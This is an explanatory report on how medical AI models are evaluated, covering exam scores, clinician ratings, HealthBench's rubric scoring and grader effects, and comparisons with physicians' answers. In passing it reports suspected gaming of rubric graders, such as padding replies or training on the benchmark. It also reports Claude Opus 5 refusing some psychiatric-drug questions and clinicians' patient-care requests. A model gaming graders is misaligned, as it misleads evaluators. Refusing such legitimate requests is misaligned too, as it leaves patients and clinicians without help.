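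This correlation probably overstates how well an exam score predicts which of two models will converse better. It appears to treat each model on each set of questions as a separate point. Some sets are harder than others in either form, and that alone produces a correlation. The figure for commercial models is even higher, 0.94, but there were only two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so most of it must reflect differences between the question sets.

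The relationship also rests on models with widely different scores, so it offers little help in choosing between two models near the exam's ceiling.

The models in these two conversation experiments all predate 2026. Oh and colleagues found only a small gap between written and conversational accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the newest models they tested. This suggests that current models may lose less accuracy here too, but that is a guess until they are given the same test.

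A simulated patient is also a language model, and it answers like one. In CRAFT-MD, it gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time and used technical medical terms in only 7% of conversations. In *AutoMedic*, GPT-4o wrote the patient profiles and played both patient and staff, while also being one of the models tested as the doctor. Four medical professionals gave a sample of the profiles an average rating of 3.5 out of 4, but a faithful profile doesn't make the simulated patient behave like a frightened person using a phone. Trials with members of the public are needed to find out how such people behave.

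A partial remedy is to use messages that patients have written. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions, and gave each of five models the patients' messages in order. GPT-4o graded each reply against the physician's. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on patients' first messages to 59 on their third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72 to 47.

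These drops are large and the questions are real, but the patients wrote their follow-ups in response to a physician, so a model had to answer questions about advice it might never have given. The next message was also the same whatever the model asked, so a model that asked the son about his mother's eyes would still not have learned the answer.

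## Clinicians' ratings of free-text answers

The altered exams still check a model's answer against an answer key. In 2022, when models' exam scores were still far below the maximum, Google researchers began asking clinicians to judge free-text answers to health questions instead.

### Two models with the same exam score

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) used 140 questions from members of the public. Most were common search-engine queries, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" The rest came from messages to the US National Library of Medicine and a set of questions about medicines.

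Two models and a panel of clinicians wrote answers to these questions. One model, Flan-PaLM, held the MedQA record at the time. The other, Med-PaLM, was Flan-PaLM with a learned prefix, a block of numbers that goes in front of every request. The team trained only the prefix, using 65 examples with answers by clinicians.

Nine clinicians from a different panel then rated the answers without knowing their source, with one clinician rating each answer. The preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), lists the twelve questions they considered. Six cover signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The others cover scientific consensus, the extent and likelihood of harm, wrong or inappropriate content, missing content, and information that would not apply to some group of patients. Five people without medical training rated how helpful the answers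 were.

| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| carry a risk of harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| be helpful (raters without medical training) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

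Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) report 67.2% for Med-PaLM in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Yet clinicians rated Med-PaLM's answers to the public's questions 31 points higher for agreement with scientific consensus, and they were five times as likely to judge Flan-PaLM's answers potentially harmful. The 65 examples used to tune Med-PaLM can't have taught it much medicine. They probably taught it what a good answer looks like, which the exam does not measure. Because the two systems were otherwise the same, the comparison is very direct evidence that models with similar exam scores can differ widely in answer quality.

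The apparent tie between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is less secure. With 140 answers and one rating each, the consensus figures have a margin of error of about four points either way, and the harm figures represent roughly eight answers on each side. Med-PaLM also did far worse than the clinicians on incorrect or inappropriate content. Its percentages for consensus and for such content add up to 111, so raters must have judged that at least 11% of its answers agreed with the consensus overall but still contained such content. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues suggest that the prefix made the answers more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes.

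Raters judged harm by estimating what might happen if somebody acted on the answer, without knowing who that person was. Their severity scale came from health care incident reporting, where physicians often disagree even though they know the circumstances. The team calls the results subjective estimates.

### Choosing between two answers

For the next model, Med-PaLM 2, Singhal, Tu and colleagues first used the same 140 questions, but now had three physicians rate each answer. The raters found 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of those written by physicians in line with consensus, and none of the twelve differences between the two groups of answers was statistically significant.

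The team then switched to comparing answers directly, using 1,066 questions from the same sources. For each question, a physician saw two answers in random order, without being told who wrote them, and judged which was better on each of nine points or called a tie. The results below cover five of those points and come from the 2023 preprint; *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2025.

| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
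|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| contains more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

Med-PaLM 2 did better than the physicians on eight of the nine points, all except inaccurate or irrelevant content. The margins were much larger than in the separate ratings, where the two nearly tied. If about 92% of the physicians' answers agreed with consensus, though, the physician's answer was probably also sound in most of the pairs that Med-PaLM 2 won on agreement with consensus. Comparison is good at detecting small differences because the rater has to look for them, but it doesn't show how small they are. A patient gains much less from getting the better of two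 sound answers than from avoiding a dangerous one.

Ratings also depend on the choice of questions. The team wrote another 240 questions meant to draw out harmful or biased answers, on topics such as drug use, suicide and racial disparities in care. Raters found only 58.5% of Med-PaLM's answers to these questions in line with consensus, compared with 76.9% of Med-PaLM 2's. The preprint gives no scores for physicians on these questions, so it is unclear whether Med-PaLM would still have matched the physicians.

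In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions that verified physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

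The three raters also scored each reply from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy. For quality, 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies had an average score of at least 4, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. For empathy, the figures were 45.1% and 4.6%.

The physicians on the forum were volunteers, and a quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. The study therefore compares ChatGPT with what a stranger can get from a doctor online. This is a lower standard than the answers in the Med-PaLM studies, which clinicians wrote with unlimited time and access to reference works. The raters were co-authors of the article, and they did not check accuracy separately.

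### Length and warmth

In both comparisons, the model's answers were much longer than the physicians'. On the 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was 338. On the forum questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Raters may have mistaken length for thoroughness, or a kind tone for competence.

Ayers and colleagues checked for the effect of length by looking only at the longer physician replies. ChatGPT's share of the preferences fell to 71.4% where the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. So length, or something that goes with it, accounts for part of the preference. It may account for more than these figures suggest, because few of these pairs can have been close in length. The longest quarter of physician replies started at just 62 words, while three quarters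 of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, addressed length more directly by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply.

Matching the lengths has a drawback, however, because extra words can be useful. One person on the forum had splashed bleach into an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied that it sounded fine and advised flushing the eye after any such accident. ChatGPT explained how to flush it (hold the eye open under a gentle stream of water for at least 15 minutes) and which symptoms would need a doctor. These details gave raters a reason beyond length to prefer ChatGPT's reply.

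Longer replies do not always get higher ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on drug treatment, although their median reply had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. In the same study, evaluators at three levels of experience each recognised the chatbot's replies in at least 69 of 70 cases, so hiding the author's name may not be enough to blind raters.

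Raters' beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their scores. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the forum comparison with a large group of online participants, who again rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. But participants also rated a reply as more empathetic if they thought a physician had written it, regardless of the real author. Chatbot replies that participants thought a physician had written received the highest empathy ratings. The chatbot's apparent warmth also came partly from the text itself, which contained more validation and more praise for seeking help.

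Warmth has some medical value. The son has to persuade a woman who hates going to the doctor, and a reply that takes her reluctance seriously may do more good than a curt one with the same facts. But a single preference mixes warmth with everything else in unknown proportions. When a runner asked the forum about a blow to the head, all three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored much higher on empathy, even though they gave the physician's reply a higher average for quality (4.67 against 4.33). On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT had the higher average for both quality and empathy, yet two of the three raters preferred the physician's reply. Perhaps they liked that it was shorter, or one enthusiastic rater pulled up ChatGPT's averages, but the scores aren't enough to tell.

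### Why each study kept its own scale

A multiple-choice exam costs about a dollar to run on a new model, but clinicians have to rate each new model's free-text answers from scratch. Comparing Med-PaLM 2 with physicians on 1,066 questions and nine criteria took about 9,500 separate judgments, and adding a third system would take thousands more. Conversations are even more work to rate. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE system with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases. Actors playing the patients went through each case twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, over three text chats each time. Specialists therefore had 600 chats to assess to evaluate one version of AMIE.

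Researchers can save work by reusing old ratings, as Singhal, Tu and colleagues did for Med-PaLM's answers to the 140 questions. But comparing old ratings with a new panel's ratings of a newer model assumes that both panels are equally strict. A slightly more lenient new panel would make the newer model look better even if its answers were no better.

The physicians who rated Med-PaLM 2 seem at first to have agreed with each other very well. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.8 on ten of the twelve questions. The team used a version of kappa that assumes chance would divide the ratings evenly among the options. For a yes-or-no question it is

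κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5,

where p is the share of cases in which two raters agree. Suppose that two physicians each mark 5% of the answers as faulty, but pick them at random. They will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers, which gives a kappa of 0.81. High agreement can therefore mean only that nearly all the answers were acceptable. The team chose this version because some faults were rare, which causes difficulties for other measures too. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer left out something important or included something unnecessary, and these are judgments on which a developer would especially want raters to agree. For the side-by-side choices, the team did not assess agreement at all.

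Studies also use different words for a good answer. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, raters gave 76% of the chatbots' replies the top mark, for comprehensive and accurate answers. The paper's discussion section cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT answered 87% of patients' questions comprehensively, and another in which 88% of its replies about breast cancer were "appropriate". These percentages are hard to compare because an appropriate reply may be far from comprehensive, and the studies asked different questions.

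A common scale would help with the wording, and researchers are still proposing new ones. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* offers ten general domains, including empathy, recognising uncertainty and giving references. In a pilot on health questions from Reddit, Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 90% favourable ratings in nine domains and GPT-5 in seven, which leaves little room to distinguish better models. For references, raters chose "not applicable" more than 30% of the time. Any scale general enough for all health questions will include items that some questions do not need and lack items that matter for only one, such as asking about the mother's eyes.

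Even a low mark on a single item is hard to act on. If a rater marks the reply to the son as omitting important information, the developer still has to find out whether the reply left out the risk to the mother's sight or the ibuprofen.

Medical schools have long used a more specific method, the objective structured clinical examination, in which a student interviews an actor playing a patient and an examiner grades the encounter against a standard rubric. As Palepu and colleagues note, two physicians with the same patient and the same information may still decide differently, so a physician writing such a rubric has to choose what to require. But the physician makes that choice once, in writing, and others can dispute it.

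A rubric for each conversation applies the same idea to chatbots. For the son's message, it replaces "omits important information" with "says that loss of vision, even brief, needs emergency care at once". This wording leaves a grader less to interpret and can be reused for every later model. Kind words and extra paragraphs earn no points unless they meet a criterion, though a long reply still has more chances to meet one.

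## How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 and published its conversations, criteria and scoring program, so anyone can run it. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI still uses HealthBench to measure its progress in health. Anthropic and Meta now report results on it too, as Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych*.

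### The conversations and their labels

The conversations resemble real chats, but none is a record of one. OpenAI generated some artificially and took others from adversarial testing, in which people look for requests that a model handles badly. It also selected the conversations for difficulty, so a score of 60% is weak evidence of how often a model answers everyday health questions well. The users include laypeople and clinicians, and the conversations cover 49 languages and 26 medical specialties.

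Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model's task is "to provide the best possible response", according to OpenAI, as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*. The test ends after that one reply, so it can reward a model for asking a good question but, unlike CRAFT-MD, cannot show whether the model would use the answer.

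Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The descriptions below follow *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The counts come from *HealthBench*, the notes to the version of the test in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmark programs.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local diseases, resources and customs |
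| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Expresses doubt where the case or the evidence is unclear |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Speaks differently to a layperson and a doctor |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices that important facts are missing and asks for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Sends people to urgent care when they need it, and only then |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Summarises notes, interprets test results or drafts documents correctly |
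| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

Each criterion also has a label, called an axis, for the quality it tests. There are five:

- Completeness (39% of criteria): the reply includes all the important information.
- Accuracy (33%): its statements are correct, and it signals doubt where the evidence is weak.
- Context awareness (16%): it takes account of who is asking and where they live, and asks for clarification when necessary.
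- Communication quality (8%): it is clear, well organised and no more technical than the user can follow.
- Instruction following (4%): it does what the user asked, for example by using a requested format, without compromising safety.

A program can calculate a separate score for each theme or axis. The shares also influence the overall score. Nearly two criteria in five ask whether the reply included something, so a model that adds another paragraph has more to gain than one that makes its existing paragraphs clearer. (These are shares of the number of criteria. The shares of points could differ.)

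### From points to a percentage

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose that a woman types this into a chatbot:

> my husbands face has dropped on one side and he cant hold his tea. should he lie down for a bit?

These are signs of a stroke. The time they began also matters, because some treatments are safe only in the first hours. A physician might write the four criteria below, and the last columns show how two models might reply.

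| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | met | not met |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +7 | not met | met |
| Uses plain words | +5 | met | met |
| Advises waiting to see whether he improves | −8 | not met | met |
| Points earned | | 15 | 4 |

The score of a reply is

(points of all the criteria it meets) / (sum of the positive points in the rubric).

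The positive points add up to 22. The first reply scores 15/22, or 68%, and the second scores 4/22, or 18%. The denominator excludes negative points, so a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100%.

The second reply could leave the husband unable to speak, yet it still scores above zero. The physician would have had to set the penalty at −12 to cancel the points for the question and the plain words. A reply containing only a plainly worded refusal to give medical advice would score 5/22, or 23%. It seems right that this reply would rank above the second, but the gap is only five percentage points.

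Each score is a share of its rubric's total positive points, so points from different rubrics are not comparable. The ten points for emergency care are worth 45 percentage points here but would be worth 10 in a rubric with 100 positive points. Every conversation counts equally in the overall average, whether it is about a stroke or the layout of a clinic letter.

Some rubrics penalise a single omission much more heavily. Ravichandran and colleagues at the company Synduct describe how its medical assistant, DR. INFO, answered a HealthBench message from a clinician whose patient had haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The patient was bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure kept dropping even after treatment with clotting factor. The paper lists criteria that give 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning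 fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. Another criterion deducts 10 points for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help.

DR. INFO's reply mentioned the fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help. It scored −3 of a possible 25 points on these criteria, or −12%. If it had told the clinician to call for help immediately, it would have scored 17 points, or 68%. The omission lowered the score by 80 percentage points because the rubric awarded points for including this instruction and deducted points for leaving it out.

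A single reply can therefore score below zero. OpenAI's scoring program keeps these negative scores when it averages over conversations and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. Both Inspect Evals and Flathers and colleagues confirm this. No reply can score more than 100%, so the limit matters only for very weak models, whose average could fall below zero.

The order of these steps can change the result. Ravichandran and colleagues print a procedure that raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model's two replies scored 68% and −12%, the average would be 28% by OpenAI's method and 34% by theirs. The difference grows with the number of negative scores, so it would be largest on difficult conversations.

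### How the grader decides

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. It gives a verdict and a short explanation for one criterion per request, so grading one model on the full benchmark takes more than 48,000 requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

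The grader's instructions, which Flathers and colleagues reprint in full, require a reply to meet every part of a criterion. For example, one HealthBench criterion is worth 5 points and requires a reply to both answer the user's question and recommend professional advice. A reply that only answers the question earns no points.

Criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including" are an exception. A reply can meet them without mentioning all, or even any, of the listed examples. The instructions give the example of a criterion about unpleasant effects of iron tablets on the stomach and bowels, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A reply that mentions only cramps still meets it.

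That is sensible for iron tablets, but it would award points too easily on the rubric for the son's message. One criterion gives 5 points for asking about "other symptoms, such as changes in vision or a tender scalp". A reply that asked only whether the mother had a fever would meet it, even though asking about her vision is what could save her sight. A physician who wanted to require that question would have to write a separate criterion for it, without "such as".

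For a criterion with negative points, the grader must report whether the fault occurred, so a reply that avoids the fault should receive "not met". The instructions explain this with two examples, presumably because a model can easily confuse "this reply is good" with "this criterion is met". That mistake would reverse the criterion's effect. In the stroke case, the first reply would lose 8 points for advice it never gave, and its score would drop from 68% to 32%.

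The procedure gives repeatable results when others follow it closely. Flathers and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 1,000 HealthBench conversations using OpenAI's grader and settings. The model scored 15.7%, compared with OpenAI's published 16%.

### The Consensus and Hard subsets

Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. The exceptions are 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated and which recur across many conversations. HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations that have at least one consensus criterion with positive points, and grades replies only on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians applying these criteria to actual replies still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

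In one of these conversations, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse quickly and that the patient's oxygen level is still dropping. Ravichandran and colleagues list two criteria, each worth 5 points. The reply must make an emergency referral early and clearly, and must not ask for unnecessary information. DR. INFO suggested a combination of antibiotics but made no emergency referral. It scored 50% because it didn't ask for unnecessary information.

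Results on this subset usually appear as error rates. In OpenAI's original tests, its o1 model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each had an error rate of 8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 12%. These models already had little room to improve in 2025, so the subset is more useful for finding basic failures than for ranking the best models.

HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of early 2025 did badly. The best of those models, OpenAI's o3, scored 32%. Most recent reports use this subset because it leaves more room for progress.

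Models score low when a case is difficult, but also when a rubric is wrong or demands something that few physicians would think of. The conversations in HealthBench Hard were selected for low scores, so both kinds are probably more common there than in the full set. Some of the points models miss there may therefore be ones that no sensible reply would earn.

### The worst of several replies

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a dangerous one the next. An average score hides this variation, so HealthBench also measures worst-case performance, which The Decoder describes as the quality of a model's least helpful reply. The evaluator has the model answer each conversation several times, then averages the lowest scores from each conversation.

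Suppose that a model gives the woman with the sick husband the first reply 95% of the time and the second reply 5% of the time. Its average score is 66%, barely below the 68% of a model that never advises waiting. If it answers 16 times, the probability of at least one dangerous reply is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

The expected worst score is then about 40%, whereas with four answers it would be 59%. An occasional lapse that barely lowers the average greatly lowers the worst score.

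The worst-of-16 score is more relevant to a company with millions of users, for whom a one-in-twenty lapse happens many times a day. It doesn't describe a typical person's experience, because no single user receives the worst of 16 replies. The score can also reflect grading mistakes. OpenAI's program runs the grader, GPT-4.1, with some randomness, and the lowest of 16 scores is more likely than the others to include an unfairly harsh verdict. At the launch, OpenAI said its newer models had improved greatly on worst-case performance but still needed to improve.

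### Scores from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's own tests produced the first scores. On the full benchmark, these were 60% for o3, 54% for xAI's Grok 3, 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48% for GPT-4.1 and 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported scores on HealthBench Hard of 46% for GPT-5, then 40% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for GPT-5.2.

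The newest comparison on HealthBench Hard is in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) from NAVER, a South Korean internet company. The report presents a medical model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. NAVER tested this model and others on HealthBench Hard and several exams, using GPT-5-mini to grade the HealthBench responses. The table shows some of the results with reasoning switched on. MedXpertQA is the harder of the two exams in the table.

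| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B (NAVER) | 94.4% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 59.5% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 94.8% | 48.1% | 34.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 92.3% | 38.6% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.4% | 58.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 71.3% | 23.1% |

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro score within 0.2 points of each other on MedQA but up to 19 points apart on HealthBench Hard. Gemini has the highest score in the table on both exams and the lowest on the conversations. MedQA would be almost no help to a developer or hospital choosing between these three models, but HealthBench Hard would help a good deal, provided that its score differences reflect the quality of the replies.

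The results for NAVER's own model raise some doubt about that. KMed-31B is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. NAVER generated artificial consultations in which users often left out relevant facts or started from a mistaken assumption. It first trained KMed-31B on another model's replies to some of these consultations, then rewarded it for replies that met model-written rubrics. Separate training on exam questions maintained its medical knowledge. Its HealthBench Hard score rose from 23.8% to 51.5%, while both exam scores changed by at most 0.1 points.

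Gemma may already have had enough medical knowledge and needed to learn how to use it in a conversation, much as 65 examples had improved Med-PaLM's answers without raising its exam score. Alternatively, it may have learned to produce what graders reward. NAVER's report notes that longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and the scores in the table are not corrected for length. Claude Opus 5 remained ten points ahead of KMed-31B on HealthBench Professional, so KMed-31B's lead on HealthBench Hard did not carry over to clinicians' requests.

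Training a model to do well on rubrics can also lower its scores on other benchmarks. The report cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, that raised another model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5% to 33.2% while its MedXpertQA score fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. Some developers also use HealthBench while building their models. The team behind Cura 1T, a medical model, used feedback from HealthBench to improve the training data and choose between versions, so the model's later HealthBench scores are no longer an independent test.

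NAVER's 36.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's 46% for GPT-5 come from different graders, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's models have got worse. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*, an independent list of published scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1%, or 33.1% after a correction for length.

In Inspect Evals, with GPT-4o mini as grader and a sample of 250 conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% on HealthBench Hard, compared with 2% in OpenAI's tests. On the full benchmark, o3 scored lower than in OpenAI's tests, at 50.5% instead of 60%. Differences in the samples and the models' settings may also have contributed to these gaps. Flathers and colleagues isolated the effect of the grader by giving the same stored replies to three graders. The graders ranked 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores 12 points higher on average than the strictest. Scores from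 a single table are therefore much safer to compare than scores from different reports.

The same caution applies to the highest published result on HealthBench Hard, Synduct's 68% for DR. INFO. Synduct tested its own product and compared it with scores that OpenAI had published for other models. If Synduct also raised each negative score to zero, as its printed procedure does, part of DR. INFO's lead over GPT-5 comes from how the scores were calculated.

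### What the average hides

Suppose a model scores 60% on every theme, and an update then makes it score zero on every emergency referral. These make up 9.6% of the conversations, so its overall score drops to 54%, the same as Grok 3's in 2025. Readers could not tell from the two models' overall scores that one of them scores zero on emergencies. They could tell from scores by theme, which OpenAI published for its first set of models.

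HealthBench has no such breakdown by medical subject, because its labels describe how a model should behave, not which illness the conversation is about. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health* that RAND posted in October, examined what this means for mental health. It identified 332 mental-health conversations among the 5,000, and their subjects were very unevenly distributed.

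| Subject | Share of mental-health conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

A person with psychosis may believe that neighbours are poisoning the water and ask a chatbot how to prove it. A good reply must neither strengthen the belief nor drive the person away. With three such conversations in HealthBench, a model's score on all of them could drop from 60% to zero, and its overall score would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. Even a separate mental-health score would fall by only about half a percentage point.

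Flathers and colleagues searched the same benchmark and found 610 mental-health conversations. They had Claude Opus 4.8 screen all 5,000, and three clinicians then reviewed the candidates without seeing the model's labels. To check for missed conversations, they mixed in 150 that the model had rejected. The clinicians accepted nine of these, so the team searched again. The difference between 332 and 610 probably reflects a broader definition, since their set includes sleep problems, dementia and questions about psychiatric drugs. Pregnancy and the period after birth were again the largest subject, with 112 conversations, while suicide and self-harm accounted for 19.

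There is weaker evidence that the overall average misrepresents performance on mental health as a whole. In the *BMJ Mental Health* analysis, scores on mental-health conversations ranged from 3.4 points below the overall scores to 4.7 points above them. Gaps of that size could partly be chance, since the analysis sampled 500 conversations. Flathers and colleagues also found similar scores. GPT-4.1 scored 51% on their mental-health set and 48% on the full benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53% and 52%.

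So a model's overall score is a fair guide to its average mental-health score. But the mental-health average has the same defect as the overall score, because it largely reflects postpartum depression, anxiety and other common problems. A close match between the two scores doesn't show how well the model handles psychosis or suicidal crisis, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

The *BMJ Mental Health* analysis proposes that HealthBench and similar benchmarks publish how their content is divided among medical subjects and report a score for each. It also recommends reporting results by subgroup and type of failure, comparing them with meaningful standards such as the performance of human experts, and repeating the analyses, with version numbers, as models and graders change.

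Reporting types of failure would have shown refusals that barely affect current models' average scores. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care. Leaving these out would raise its score only from 62.0% to 63.1%, but for someone asking about their medication, a refusal is a different problem from a slightly incomplete answer.

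Developers could do much of this with almost no extra work. Flathers and colleagues published a list of their 610 conversations, so a company that has stored its HealthBench results can calculate a mental-health score without generating or grading any new replies. In their tests, the five best models scored between 61.0% and 62.7%, too close to tell apart. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 5.9 points lower than the company's older Kimi K2.6, a decline that a developer looking only at general benchmarks could easily miss.

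Filtering cannot make up for missing conversations, however. In the Inspect Evals tests on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 1.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points between conversations (1.9 × √250). A score for suicidal crisis based on 15 conversations would have a margin of error of about 15 points. For psychosis, with three conversations, the margin would be about 34 points, too wide to distinguish a good model from a poor one. Physicians would have to write rubrics for many more conversations about psychosis before a separate score for it could be useful.

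## Comparisons of models with physicians' own answers

A HealthBench score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a doctor would score on the same conversations. OpenAI has asked physicians to write their own replies and published comparisons with its models in May 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. Its newest system did better than the physicians each time. OpenAI designed all three tests, chose the conversations and reported the results.

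### Physicians with and without a model's help

In the first comparison, physicians answered HealthBench conversations under three conditions. They wrote unaided, could start from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models, or could start from replies by its April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI graded all the replies against the rubrics.

The replies physicians wrote without a model's help scored lowest, The Decoder reported. Physicians who started from the September 2024 models' replies improved them, so doctor and model together did better than either alone. Physicians who started from the April 2025 models' replies did not improve them. GPT-4.1 and o3 by themselves matched or beat the physicians on all five axes, including accuracy and communication.

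The September result suggests that the physicians knew more than their unaided scores reflect. A doctor who reads a draft reply to the son about his mother's headaches will probably notice if her eyesight is missing and add it. Without a draft, the same doctor might write only two sentences.

The April result is harder to interpret. The newer replies may already have been as good as a physician could make them, or physicians may have improved them in ways that no rubric criterion covered, which would not have raised the score. For example, a doctor who cuts a reply from eight paragraphs to three so that a son can read it to his mother over the phone has arguably improved it, but may well lose points. OpenAI also cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions.

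### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, along with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified US health professionals. The benchmark's 525 tasks are requests from clinicians rather than the public. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a paper from the health software company TietAI, reports that 236 are consultations about diagnosis or treatment, 142 are writing and documentation tasks, and 147 are research questions.

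OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, describes how OpenAI built the benchmark. For each example, a physician wrote a conversation with the chatbot and a rubric for the next reply, and gave a rating from 1 to 7. Other physicians then checked the realism, difficulty and rubric, and settled ambiguities, so at least three physicians adjudicated every example. OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate examples, deliberately favouring difficult ones, which are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the candidates. About a third of the tasks come from adversarial testing, in which physicians tried to make the model fail.

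For the physician baseline, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. The scoring formula is that of the original HealthBench, with an added adjustment for length. GPT-5.4 did the grading, so the grader and the best-scoring system ran on the same model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results:

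| Who wrote the replies | Score | Difference from the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

A score is the share of the points that another physician thought a good reply should earn, on tasks picked for difficulty, so the physicians' score does not mean that they got more than half of their answers wrong. ChatGPT for Clinicians scores 59 on these tasks, but OpenAI reports that before the launch, doctors tried it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its replies safe and accurate.

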